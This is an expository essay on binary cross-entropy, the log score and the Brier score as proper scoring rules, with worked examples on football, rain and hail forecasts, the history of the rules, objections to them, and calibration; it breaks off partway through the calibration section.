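# Binary cross-entropy as a proper scoring rule for probabilities over a partition

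## Forecasts, partitions and scores

Binary cross-entropy is a formula for grading the probability a forecaster gave to an event, once it is known whether the event happened. The grade is a penalty, which is small if the forecaster gave a high probability to what happened and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Statisticians call such formulas scoring rules. Meteorologists grade weather forecasts with them, economists use them to draw out people's beliefs, and engineers train machine-learning models by minimising them.

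Binary cross-entropy applies to a single yes-or-no event. When a question has more than two possible answers, a forecaster gives a probability to each. We can then apply binary cross-entropy to every answer separately and add up the penalties, or score only the probability given to the correct answer. Under either method, a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probabilities she believes. But the two methods produce different scores for the same forecast, and they can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders.

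### A match with three possible results

A league football match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win. One of these must happen and no two can happen together, so the list is a *partition*. Each entry is a *cell*, and the one that happens is the *true cell*. "Home win" and "away win" alone are not a partition because they leave out the draw, and "home win", "draw" and "the away side scores" are not one because they overlap. Philosophers use the word in the same sense. *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (Lewis and Fallis, 2016) defines a partition as a set of propositions that are exhaustive and mutually exclusive.

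Suppose a forecaster gives the home win a probability of 0.5, the draw 0.3 and the away win 0.2. Each number is a *report*, and together they form a list, or vector, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The reports add up to 1, as the axioms of probability require over any partition. Reports that obey the axioms are *coherent*.

The result can be written in the same form, with 1 for the true cell and 0 for the others, so a home win is y = (1, 0, 0) and a draw is y = (0, 1, 0). *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of how to assess and improve the probabilities that machine-learning classifiers produce, codes outcomes this way. The perfect forecast is then the outcome vector, and one can measure cell by cell how far any other forecast fell short of it.

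### What makes a scoring rule proper

A *scoring rule* is a function that takes a report and an outcome and returns a number. The literature has two conventions for whether a higher or lower number is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards for the forecaster to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties and note that most recent work does the same. Under the penalty convention, lower is better, and formulas that treat scores as rewards need their signs reversed.

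Nobody knows the penalty before the match. What one can work out in advance is the *expected penalty*, the average over the possible results with each result weighted by its true probability. Write q for the vector of true probabilities and S(p, i) for the penalty on report p when cell i happens. For n cells the expected penalty is

E(p, q) = q₁S(p, 1) + q₂S(p, 2) + … + qₙS(p, n).

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected penalty, possibly in a tie with other reports:

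E(q, q) ≤ E(p, q) for every p and every q.

It is *strictly proper* if there are no ties, that is, if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

The zero-one score, a crude rule that Gneiting and Raftery discuss, shows the difference between the two definitions. The penalty is 0 if the cell with the highest reported probability comes true and 1 if it does not. A forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) cannot lower her expected penalty by reporting different probabilities. But she could report (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) and receive the same penalty whatever the result, because the home win still has the highest probability. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

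Other plausible rules fail altogether. One might charge the plain distance between report and outcome, so that a report of 0.7 costs 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.7, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.3. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the general result as an exercise: under this rule the best report is 1 whenever the true probability is above one half, and 0 whenever it is below. (Readers who consult the notes should know that they swap the letters, with p for the truth and q for the prediction.)

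The "true probability" q in these definitions can be read in two ways, and the inequality is the same for both. If q is what the forecaster believes, propriety is about honesty, because she expects no other report to give her a lower penalty. If q is the event's real chance or long-run frequency, propriety is about accuracy, because over many forecasts the person whose reports match the real chances will have the lower average penalty.

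As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, a scoring rule also stays proper if one multiplies it by a positive constant or adds an amount that depends only on the outcome, because the best report doesn't change. Halving the score or taking logarithms to another base therefore leaves a forecaster's incentives the same, but it greatly affects comparisons between numbers from different publications.

### Four formulas

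**Binary cross-entropy** is the penalty for one yes-or-no event with report p:

−ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

With y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the loss in both cases is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], because one of the two terms is always multiplied by zero. If the event happens, the loss is 0.105 for a report of 0.9, 0.693 for 0.5, 2.303 for 0.1 and 4.605 for 0.01. The loss is infinite for a report of exactly 0, but it grows slowly as the report approaches 0. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, observes that even a one-in-a-trillion outcome gives a loss of only about 40 bits, the unit used with logarithms to base 2. In natural logarithms that is about 27.6.

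**Summed binary cross-entropy** is the same penalty, worked out for every cell of a partition and added up:

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

The **log score** is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true cell, k:

−ln pₖ.

The **Brier score**, the standard comparison for the logarithmic rules, adds up squared differences:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Now let the home side win after the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The home-win cell came true, so its binary cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The draw did not happen, and its report of 0.3 costs −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The away win costs −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The sum over cells is 1.273. The log score is the first of these terms alone, 0.693, and it would be the same if the forecaster had put all of the remaining 0.5 on the draw. The Brier score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The other two results cost more:

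| Result | Summed binary cross-entropy | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.273 | 0.693 | 0.38 |
| Draw | 2.120 | 1.204 | 0.78 |
| Away win | 2.659 | 1.609 | 0.98 |

Only comparisons within a column mean anything, since each rule has its own scale.

If the forecaster's reports are also the true probabilities, her expected penalties are 1.804, 1.030 and 0.62. Suppose she instead reports a bolder forecast of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) while the true probabilities stay the same. Half the time the home side wins, and her log score is 0.357 instead of 0.693. In the other half, her penalties increase on average by more than they fall when the home side wins, so her expected penalties rise to 1.964, 1.122 and 0.68. All three rules are strictly proper, so any other departure from the true probabilities would also raise her expected penalties. This one comparison doesn't prove that, but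 for binary cross-entropy the proof takes little more than a line of calculus.

The two best-known rules in the table differ in that the usual Brier score covers every cell, while the usual log score covers only the true one. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the forecast-grading software package scoringrules, explains that any proper rule for yes-or-no events can be applied to each category and the results added up. This gives the Brier score when the rule is the squared difference, and summed binary cross-entropy when the rule is binary cross-entropy. The documentation notes that the more common logarithmic rule uses only the probability of the true cell, but the summed version is the one that corresponds to the Brier score.

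All these penalties apply to individual forecasts, whereas *calibration* is a property of a long run of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability p she reports, the event happens on a fraction p of the occasions when she reports it. For example, it snows on 90% of the days for which she gave a 90% chance of snow.

### Brier's rain and Good's logarithm

The squared rule comes from the United States Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them were tempted to game the grading system, because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would not push them to forecast something other than what they expected. His classes already formed a partition, since they were "mutually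 exclusive and exhaustive", and he coded the outcome as 1 or 0.

Brier tried the score on ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster's average score was 0.19, on a scale from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome every time. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another, but knew that it would rain on three of the ten, could have reported 0.3 every time and scored 0.42. Reporting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Bureau staff had by then used the score for several months on experimental six-hour forecasts. Brier attributed some of their early complaints to disillusionment at how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

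Two years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in "Rational Decisions" (1952). Accounts differ on who originated the idea of a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel name Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy as the first to state propriety clearly, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to Good, and the word "proper" apparently to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. Brier's own result was narrower than the modern definition. He showed that, among forecasters who repeat the same report on every occasion, the one who reports the observed frequencies gets the best score.

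Public forecasting platforms use both rules to score forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel mention Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the logarithmic score.

### The same formulas under other names

Meteorologists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers adopted these rules largely for their own purposes and gave them their own names. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) lists four names for the log score in one definition: logarithmic loss, cross-entropy loss, log-loss and ignorance score. The philosophers Lewis and Fallis call it the "simple log rule", and *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, calls it the "local log" measure.

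Summed binary cross-entropy has fewer names. Lewis and Fallis call a rule symmetric when it treats a true proposition's distance from truth in the same way as a false proposition's distance from falsity, so the sum is the symmetric log rule in their sense. In machine learning, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) uses "one-vs-rest risk" for the expected value of any yes-or-no penalty on one class against all the others. When the penalty is binary cross-entropy, the sum of these risks over the classes is the expected value of summed binary cross-entropy.

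"Log loss" and "cross-entropy" can each mean either binary cross-entropy or the log score. With two cells the confusion is harmless. If the reports are 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, and it rains, the log score is −ln 0.7. The binary cross-entropy is also −ln 0.7 for the rain cell, and it is −ln(1 − 0.3), the same number, for the no-rain cell. The sum of the two binary cross-entropies is therefore twice the log score. The Brier score doubles in the same way, and McCutcheon notes that people often use a "half Brier" score, with one squared difference instead of two, when there are only two cells. With three or more cells, the log score and the sum are different rules, so a reader who sees only the word "cross-entropy" has to check which formula the writer means.

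| Score | Statistics and meteorology | Machine learning | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | log score for a binary outcome (scoringrules) | log loss, negative log probability loss (*Proper Scoring Rules*) | – |
| Summed binary cross-entropy | binary log score summed over categories (scoringrules) | sum of one-vs-rest risks, in expectation (*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification*) | symmetric log rule |
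| Log score | logarithmic score, ignorance score, predictive deviance (Gneiting and Raftery) | log-loss, cross-entropy (*Classifier Calibration*) | simple log rule (Lewis and Fallis), logarithmic rule (McCutcheon) |
| Brier score | quadratic score (Gneiting and Raftery) | squared loss (*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*) | simple Brier rule (Lewis and Fallis), quadratic rule (McCutcheon) |

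## Rain tomorrow: why binary cross-entropy rewards the true probability

Take one event, rain tomorrow. Its true probability is q, and the forecaster reports p. She pays −ln p if it rains and −ln(1 − p) if it stays dry, so her expected penalty is

E(p, q) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

A higher report makes a wet day cheaper for her and a dry day dearer. To find where the two effects balance, differentiate with respect to p:

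dE/dp = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q)/(p(1 − p)).

(Over the common denominator the numerator is −q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and the two qp terms cancel.)

The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. If rain is possible but not certain, the expected penalty therefore falls as p rises to q and increases after that, so it is lower at p = q than at any other report between 0 and 1. Reports of exactly 0 or 1 have an infinite expected penalty. If rain is certain, the expected penalty is −ln p, which is lowest only at p = 1. Likewise, if a dry day is certain, the expected penalty is lowest only at p = 0. Binary cross-entropy is therefore strictly proper.

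Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7.

| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty | Extra cost over the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both miss the true probability of 0.7 by 0.2, but 0.9 raises the expected logarithmic penalty nearly twice as far above its minimum as 0.5 does. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that when the true probability is not one half, of two reports equally far from it on either side, the one nearer to one half has the lower expected logarithmic penalty. Under the Brier score, computed as one squared difference for a single event, both reports raise the expected penalty by 0.04.

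### Entropy and divergence

The expected penalty splits into a part the forecaster can do nothing about and a part that is her own fault. Add and subtract the honest forecaster's expected penalty, and E(p, q) becomes the sum of

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

and

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The first is the *entropy* of the event, which is the same whatever p she reports. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when rain and no rain are equally likely. In the example it is 0.611. The second is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the extra expected penalty for reporting p when the true probability is q. The last column of the table lists the divergences.

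The divergence also gives a second proof of strict propriety, without calculus on the report. The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. Apply this to p/q and to (1 − p)/(1 − q), and minus the divergence is at most

q(p/q − 1) + (1 − q)((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1) = (p − q) + (q − p) = 0.

So the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q.

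The split matters when people compare average scores. In a desert where it rains one day in a thousand, the entropy is about 0.008 a day. Where the chance of rain is 50% each day, it is 0.693, and a forecaster's expected score can't go below that however well she estimates the probability. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters have faced exactly the same set of situations.

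### Bits and bank balances

Dividing a penalty by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. McCutcheon interprets the whole penalty as information the forecaster has yet to receive, and says of his weatherman that "the less he learns tomorrow, the more he knows today". Someone who gives rain a probability of 1/2 will gain one bit tomorrow whether or not it rains, because her probability for the actual outcome will double to 1. Someone who gives it 1/4 will gain two bits if it rains, because her probability of rain quadruples, but only 0.415 bits if it stays dry, because her probability of dry weather rises by a third, from 3/4 to 1.

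If the true probability of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.881 bits. A forecaster who reports 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.103 bits, and she could avoid the extra 0.222 bits by reporting 0.7.

The same quantity also appears in gambling. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives signals over a channel about the outcomes of chance events while he can still bet on them at fair odds. Kelly showed that the maximum exponential growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information.

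MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, works through a simple example with a biased coin that applies directly to rain. A bookmaker returns double the stake if it rains and keeps the stake if it doesn't, which would be fair if the chance of rain were 0.5. A bettor who believes the chance is p and wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her bank should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time. At p = 0.7 she stakes 0.4 of her bank, so rain multiplies it by 1.4 and a dry day multiplies it by 0.6.

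These multipliers, 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, are her probability for what happened divided by the bookmaker's. On each bet, the logarithm of her bank therefore grows by the bookmaker's penalty minus her own. If the true probability is 0.7, this growth averages 0.082 per bet, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the bookmaker's average excess penalty for "reporting" 0.5.

A bettor who believes 0.9 stakes 0.8 of her bank instead. Her growth per bet is 0.082 − 0.154, which is −0.071 when calculated from the unrounded values. She gradually loses her money, even though she is right that rain is more likely than the bookmaker's odds imply. If both bettors start with $100 and it rains on 70 of 100 days, the first ends with about $375,000 and the second with about 8 cents. MacKay notes that gamblers commonly stake only a fixed fraction of Kelly's amount because they fear they have overestimated their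 edge.

### Where absolute error goes wrong

If the penalty is absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 does best to report 1. When she believes q and reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, and its slope with respect to p is 1 − 2q. At q = 0.7 the slope is −0.4 whatever p is, so the expected penalty keeps falling until p reaches 1.

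Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, categorise absolute error as a rule for classification. Minimising it identifies the more likely answer but not how likely that answer is. That may be all an engineer wants (the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting things into two classes, is based on a closely related loss), but absolute error is no use for eliciting a probability.

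Curving the penalty is not enough to fix this. Buja and colleagues consider every power of the distance and find that only the square is proper. With the power 1.5, a forecaster who believes 0.7 minimises her expected penalty by reporting about 0.845. With the cube, her best report is about 0.604. Powers below 2 reward reports that are more extreme than the forecaster's belief, and powers above 2 reward reports that are closer to 0.5.

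### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The statistician Leonard Savage published a recipe in 1971 that covers all the proper rules for an event like this. It starts from a convex curve φ, one that bends upwards like a hanging chain, over the interval from 0 to 1. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write the resulting penalty as

S(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p),

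where y is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, and φ′ is the slope of the curve. MacKay draws it. Put a tangent to the curve at the report p, and extend it to both ends of the interval. The penalty is the vertical gap between curve and tangent, at the right-hand end if it rains and at the left-hand end if it doesn't.

The forecaster's expected loss is the average of the two gaps, with weights q and 1 − q. The curve's heights at the two ends average to a number that doesn't depend on her report. The tangent is a straight line, so its two end heights average to its height at q. She therefore minimizes her expected loss by choosing the tangent that is highest at q. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so no tangent can be higher at q than the curve itself. The tangent drawn at q reaches the curve there, so reporting q is optimal and the rule is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches,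 no other tangent reaches it at q, and the rule is strictly proper. Any other report increases her expected loss by the gap at q between the curve and the tangent for that report.

For binary cross-entropy the curve is

φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t),

which is the entropy turned upside down. It is zero at both ends and its slope is ln(t/(1 − t)), so the gap at the right-hand end is −φ(p) − (1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)). Most of the terms cancel and leave −ln p. The curve φ(t) = t² gives the squared error (y − p)² in the same way.

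Gneiting and Raftery prove the result in both directions, for any rule whose only infinite penalties are for giving zero probability to what happened. The converse can be shown on a graph, where the expected penalty for a fixed report is a straight line in q. Under a proper rule, the honest forecaster's expected penalty at each q is the lowest value on any of these lines. The lower edge of a family of straight lines is concave, so changing the sign of every penalty turns that edge into a convex curve and the lines into its tangents.

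### A mixture of umbrella decisions

Savage's recipe produces a proper rule from any convex curve, so it gives no reason to pick one rule over another. A theorem Mark Schervish published in 1989 supplies a reason by translating each rule into a set of practical decisions.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, introduces the theorem with a decision about whether to carry an umbrella. If Alice carries one, she loses 1 unit if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. She should carry it if her probability of rain is above 2/5. She loses at least 1 unit in the rain whatever she does, so her avoidable losses are 3 for getting wet and 2 for carrying the umbrella unnecessarily. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 3/5 and 2/5.

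Other yes-or-no decisions of this kind replace 2/5 with some other threshold c. Someone who acts on the report p loses 1 − c if it rains and p ≤ c, and loses c if it stays dry and p > c. This loss is a proper scoring rule, but a coarse one. For a given outcome, it depends only on whether p is above c, so when c = 2/5 a forecaster has no reason to prefer reporting 0.7 to reporting 0.41.

But a forecaster rarely knows who will use her forecast, or for what. One person is deciding about an umbrella and another about a wedding marquee. So give each threshold a weight w(c), which grows with how often a decision with that threshold comes up and with how much is at stake in it. Rain makes the wrong decision of everyone whose threshold was above p, and a dry day does the same to everyone whose threshold was below it. The total penalties are

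∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from p to 1, if it rains, and

∫ c w(c) dc, from 0 to p, if it stays dry.

By Schervish's theorem, every proper rule for a single event has this form, apart from some technical exceptions and up to added terms that depend only on the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has positive weight.

One can read the weight off a known rule by differentiating. The slope of the first integral with respect to p is −(1 − p)w(p). For binary cross-entropy the penalty for rain is −ln p, whose slope is −1/p, so

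w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)).

The dry-day penalty gives the same answer, since cw(c) must equal 1/(1 − c). For the Brier score, the squared error (1 − p)² has slope −2(1 − p), so the weight is 2 at every threshold. (Buja and colleagues give it as 1, which corresponds to half the squared error. This constant factor doesn't affect the forecaster's incentives.) Binary cross-entropy has a weight of 4 at a threshold of one half, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001, while the Brier score's weight stays at 2.

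Buja and colleagues also show that the slope of the expected penalty is (p − q)w(p) for any smooth proper rule. The derivative at the start of this section is one example. Adding up this slope between q and p gives the extra expected penalty for a wrong report, which comes only from the people the report misleads, those whose thresholds lie between the truth and the report. If the truth is 0.7 and the report is 0.9, the umbrella carrier with a threshold of 2/5 still makes the right choice, but someone with a threshold of 0.8 does not. Reporting 0.9 adds a larger expected penalty than reporting 0.5 because binary cross-entropy gives more weight to the thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 than to those between 0.5 and 0.7.

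So choosing a proper rule means saying which decisions matter. The Brier score fits someone who will face a bet at a price drawn at random, with every price equally likely. Binary cross-entropy fits someone whose important decisions depend on very small or very large probabilities. In Levinstein's example, whether the chance of a house fire next year is 0.01 or 0.0001 greatly affects how much insurance is worth buying, but whether it is one in a million or one in ten million makes no difference. So even here the logarithm is only a rough fit. It is a poor fit for most decisions about rain, which depend on middling probabilities.

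Buja and colleagues go further and recommend choosing the weight to suit the task. A statistical model too simple to get every probability right will get some wrong, and the weight determines which. Under the logarithm, fitting such a model to both ends of the scale can make it inaccurate at both. If only decisions near some threshold matter, they suggest a weight that peaks there. MacKay describes a rule for forecasting earthquakes in which the penalty is the reported probability p on every occasion, plus −ln p when an earthquake strikes. Its weight is 1/c, which is large near 0 and moderate near 1. This seems right for events that nobody forecasts at 99%.

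If one forecaster has a lower average penalty than another at every threshold, she wins under every proper rule, so the choice of rule makes no difference. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared next-day forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017 and found that those of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat those of the Korean Space Weather Agency whatever the forecasts were used for.

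### A one-in-a-thousand hailstorm

The rules differ most for rare events, where their weights differ most. Suppose the true probability of a destructive hailstorm tomorrow is 0.001. One forecaster reports 0.01, which is ten times too high, and another reports 0.00001, which is a hundred times too low.

| Report | Penalty if hail falls | Penalty if it does not | Extra expected cost, binary cross-entropy | Extra expected cost, Brier (one square) |
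|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.01005 | 0.0067 | 0.000081 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.00100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 11.513 | 0.00001 | 0.0036 | 0.00000098 |
| 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.000001 |

The high report has nearly twice the expected loss of the low one, even though the logarithm is known for heavily penalizing underestimates of risk. The forecaster who says 0.01 has a much lower loss on the day of the hailstorm, but her loss is slightly higher on each of the other 999 days, and together those differences outweigh the advantage. The low report would have to fall to about 1 in 2.3 million before its expected loss matched hers.

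The Brier score gives both errors tiny penalties, and the penalty for the high report is about 83 times the penalty for the low one. It also barely distinguishes a report of 0.00001 from a report of 0. This is sensible if only a picnic is at stake. But if a miss would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are justified above a probability of 0.001, so the high report would lead someone to take them and the low report would not.

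### Infinite penalties

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the logarithm was a bad way to score probabilities. His first objection, in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), concerned the case in the last row of the table, where an event given zero probability happens. He wrote that the logarithm makes this "an unforgivable sin" even when the event was extremely improbable, and he did not accept that value judgement. In 1966, Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill had singled out the log score as the only proper rule that ignores the probabilities given to wrong answers when there are more than two possible answers. In the same paper they raised a more practical difficulty, asking how one could give a student a score of minus infinity.

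McCutcheon thinks the penalty is fair, because someone who really gives an event zero probability would accept any bet against it, at any odds, and keep accepting such bets as she lost. Kelly's arithmetic supports this. A bettor who is certain of rain stakes a fraction 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 of her bank, so she loses all of it on the first dry day. The difficulty with students is also smaller than it looks. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, describes a decision analysis course at Stanford University in which students put probabilities on the four possible answers to each exam question and receive logarithmic scores. He had results for 1,030 students.

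I would put the emphasis elsewhere: the reply works for beliefs, and much less well for numbers in a file.

A printed zero may be a rounded 0.0004, or may mean only that the event did not occur in a short historical record. In the solar flare comparison, the Korean forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a method from Trinity College Dublin. On the logarithmic score, the Dublin method averaged 0.587, while the Korean average was infinite because at least one forecast of complete certainty was wrong. No number of good forecasts could then make the average finite. Unbounded penalties also cause trouble in training language models.

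The usual repair is *clipping*, which raises any report below a small number such as 0.01 to 0.01, and lowers any report above 0.99 to 0.99, before scoring. No penalty can then exceed 4.605. The rule remains proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.001 can do no better than report it. But it is no longer strictly proper, because she would do equally well with any report from 0 to 0.01. In Schervish's terms, clipping removes all the weight from thresholds below 0.01 and above 0.99, and strict propriety needs some weight everywhere. The score therefore stops distinguishing among reports within each clipped region, which hardly matters for rain but eliminates the whole comparison between 0.001 and 0.00001 for the hailstorm.

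Capping the penalty instead of the report is much worse, because it makes the rule improper and encourages some forecasters to report 0, the forecast whose infinite penalty the cap was meant to remove. Suppose the penalty when hail falls is −ln p or 4.605, whichever is smaller, and the penalty for a day without hail is unchanged. A forecaster who believes the chance of hail is 0.001 has an expected penalty of 0.0056 if she reports 0.001 and 0.0046 if she reports 0. Once the cap applies, lowering her report doesn't increase her penalty if hail falls, and it slightly reduces her penalty if hail doesn't fall. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.027 does best to report 0.

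MacKay mentions a simpler policy, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, under which forecasters never report a probability of exactly 0 or 1. This restricts what forecasters can report and leaves the scoring rule unchanged.

### Hypersensitivity

Selten's next objection applies even when no probability is exactly zero. He called a rule hypersensitive if two forecasts can be arbitrarily close, with every probability above zero, and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount in expected score. The logarithmic rule is hypersensitive. If the true probability is 0.001, any lower report is within 0.001 of it, yet the extra expected loss grows without limit as the report approaches 0. Selten thought this unreasonable because there is seldom any good theoretical basis for choosing 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰, and that choice could decide a comparison between two theories.

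McCutcheon replies that, on average, it hardly ever does. He imagines a coin toss with three possible results: heads, tails and "other", which covers landing on edge or flying off into space. If the true probability of "other" is 10⁻⁵ and someone reports 10⁻⁵⁰, the penalty is enormous when "other" occurs, but that happens so rarely that the expected extra penalty is only about 0.001. The same holds for the hailstorm, where a forecaster would have to report a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴³⁸ to incur an expected extra penalty of even 1. For partitions with a huge number of small cells, such as all the ways a knockout tournament could unfold, McCutcheon says there are usually good grounds for preferring one tiny probability to another, because a forecaster can build the probability up match by match.

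This answers the objection about averages, but Selten also worried about comparisons, which people make on finite records. Over 1,000 days with one hailstorm, the forecaster who said 0.00001 has a total penalty of 11.5 and the one who said 0.01 has 14.6. With two hailstorms, the totals are 23.0 and 19.2, which reverses the ranking. About 26% of such 1,000-day records will have two or more hailstorms. Under the Brier score, the ranking would not reverse until there were six.

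So a single day can decide which forecaster ranks higher. Whether that is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. Two hailstorms in 1,000 days are about 44 times as probable under the high forecaster's figure as under the low one's, and the gap of 3.8 between their totals is the logarithm of that ratio. The scores shift sharply because the evidence strongly favors one forecast over the other. But they can't be used to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one, and with events this rare, 1,000 days is a short record.

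### Asymmetry

The last objection concerns fairness between rival theories. Suppose one theory puts the chance of hail at 0.001, another puts it at 0.01, and one of them is right. Selten argued that the wrong theory should count as equally far from the truth whichever one it is, a property he called *neutrality*. Kullback-Leibler divergence violates it. The divergence is 0.0067 when the truth is 0.001 and the report is 0.01, but 0.0141 when the two are swapped. The corresponding expected loss under the Brier score is 0.000081 either way. As Bickel recounts, Selten proved that the quadratic rule is the only one that satisfies neutrality, and Savage had already shown this for events with two outcomes.

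The imbalance comes from how binary cross-entropy weights people's thresholds. In both cases the forecast misleads people whose thresholds lie between 0.001 and 0.01, and the lowest of these thresholds get the most weight. A wrong decision does little harm when the threshold is close to the true probability, because the decision was nearly a toss-up. The most heavily weighted decisions are therefore near toss-ups if the true probability is 0.001, but clear mistakes if it is 0.01.

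McCutcheon argues against neutrality by criticising the Brier score, because he holds that accepting either means accepting the other. One forecaster gives probability 1/2 to an event A whose true probability is 1/4. Another gives 1/4 to an independent event B whose true probability is 1/2. These errors add the same amount to their expected Brier scores. Suppose each also forecasts the other's event correctly and recognises that the two events are independent. Neither has made a new mistake, but when they are scored on the four combinations of A and B, their expected Brier scores are 48/64 for the first and 49/64 for the second, so their errors are no longer penalised equally.

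Under the log score the extra penalties are 0.131 and 0.144 both before and after the change, because the divergences of independent events add up and a correct forecast adds zero. McCutcheon concludes that the Brier score's measure of "distance from the truth" is defective, and that neutrality should be abandoned with it. The example does show that the Brier score's neutrality depends on how one poses the question, but not that an asymmetric penalty is desirable in itself. The argument from thresholds seems to me a better case for that, though it will persuade only those who care about decisions at the extremes. The additivity defence also applies to binary cross-entropy only for a single event, where it coincides with the log score. Binary cross-entropy summed over the four combinations is not additive in this way.

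## A hundred days of rain forecasts: what calibration is and how the score measures it

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, tomorrow's weather can't prove her wrong, because her forecast allows for both outcomes. But a run of forecasts can show that she isn't calibrated, for example if it rained on 70% of the days when she said 30%. Meteorologists call calibration *reliability*.

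Suppose three forecasters cover the same 100 days, 30 of them wet. A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. B says 10% on 60 days, 6 of which are wet, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which are wet. C says 5% on the days when B says 10%, and 80% on the days when B says 60%.

| Forecaster | Report on 60 days (6 wet) | Report on 40 days (24 wet) | Average binary cross-entropy | Average Brier score (one square) |
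|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| B | 10% | 60% | 0.464 | 0.150 |
| C | 5% | 80% | 0.519 | 0.168 |

A and B are calibrated and C is not. C still has a lower average penalty than A under both rules.

### Splitting the average penalty

Group the days by report. Let wⱼ be the share of days in group j, pⱼ the report on those days and fⱼ the fraction of them that were wet. The average binary cross-entropy within the group is

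−fⱼ ln pⱼ − (1 − fⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ).

This is the expected penalty for a single rain forecast, with the observed frequency fⱼ in place of the true probability. It therefore splits in the same way, into the entropy H(fⱼ) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(fⱼ, pⱼ). Over all the groups,

average penalty = Σ wⱼH(fⱼ) + Σ wⱼD(fⱼ, pⱼ).

The second sum is the *miscalibration*, which is zero only if every report equals the frequency in its group. For C, the 5% reports contribute 0.012 and the 80% reports 0.042. Their total, 0.054, is the whole difference between C's score and B's.

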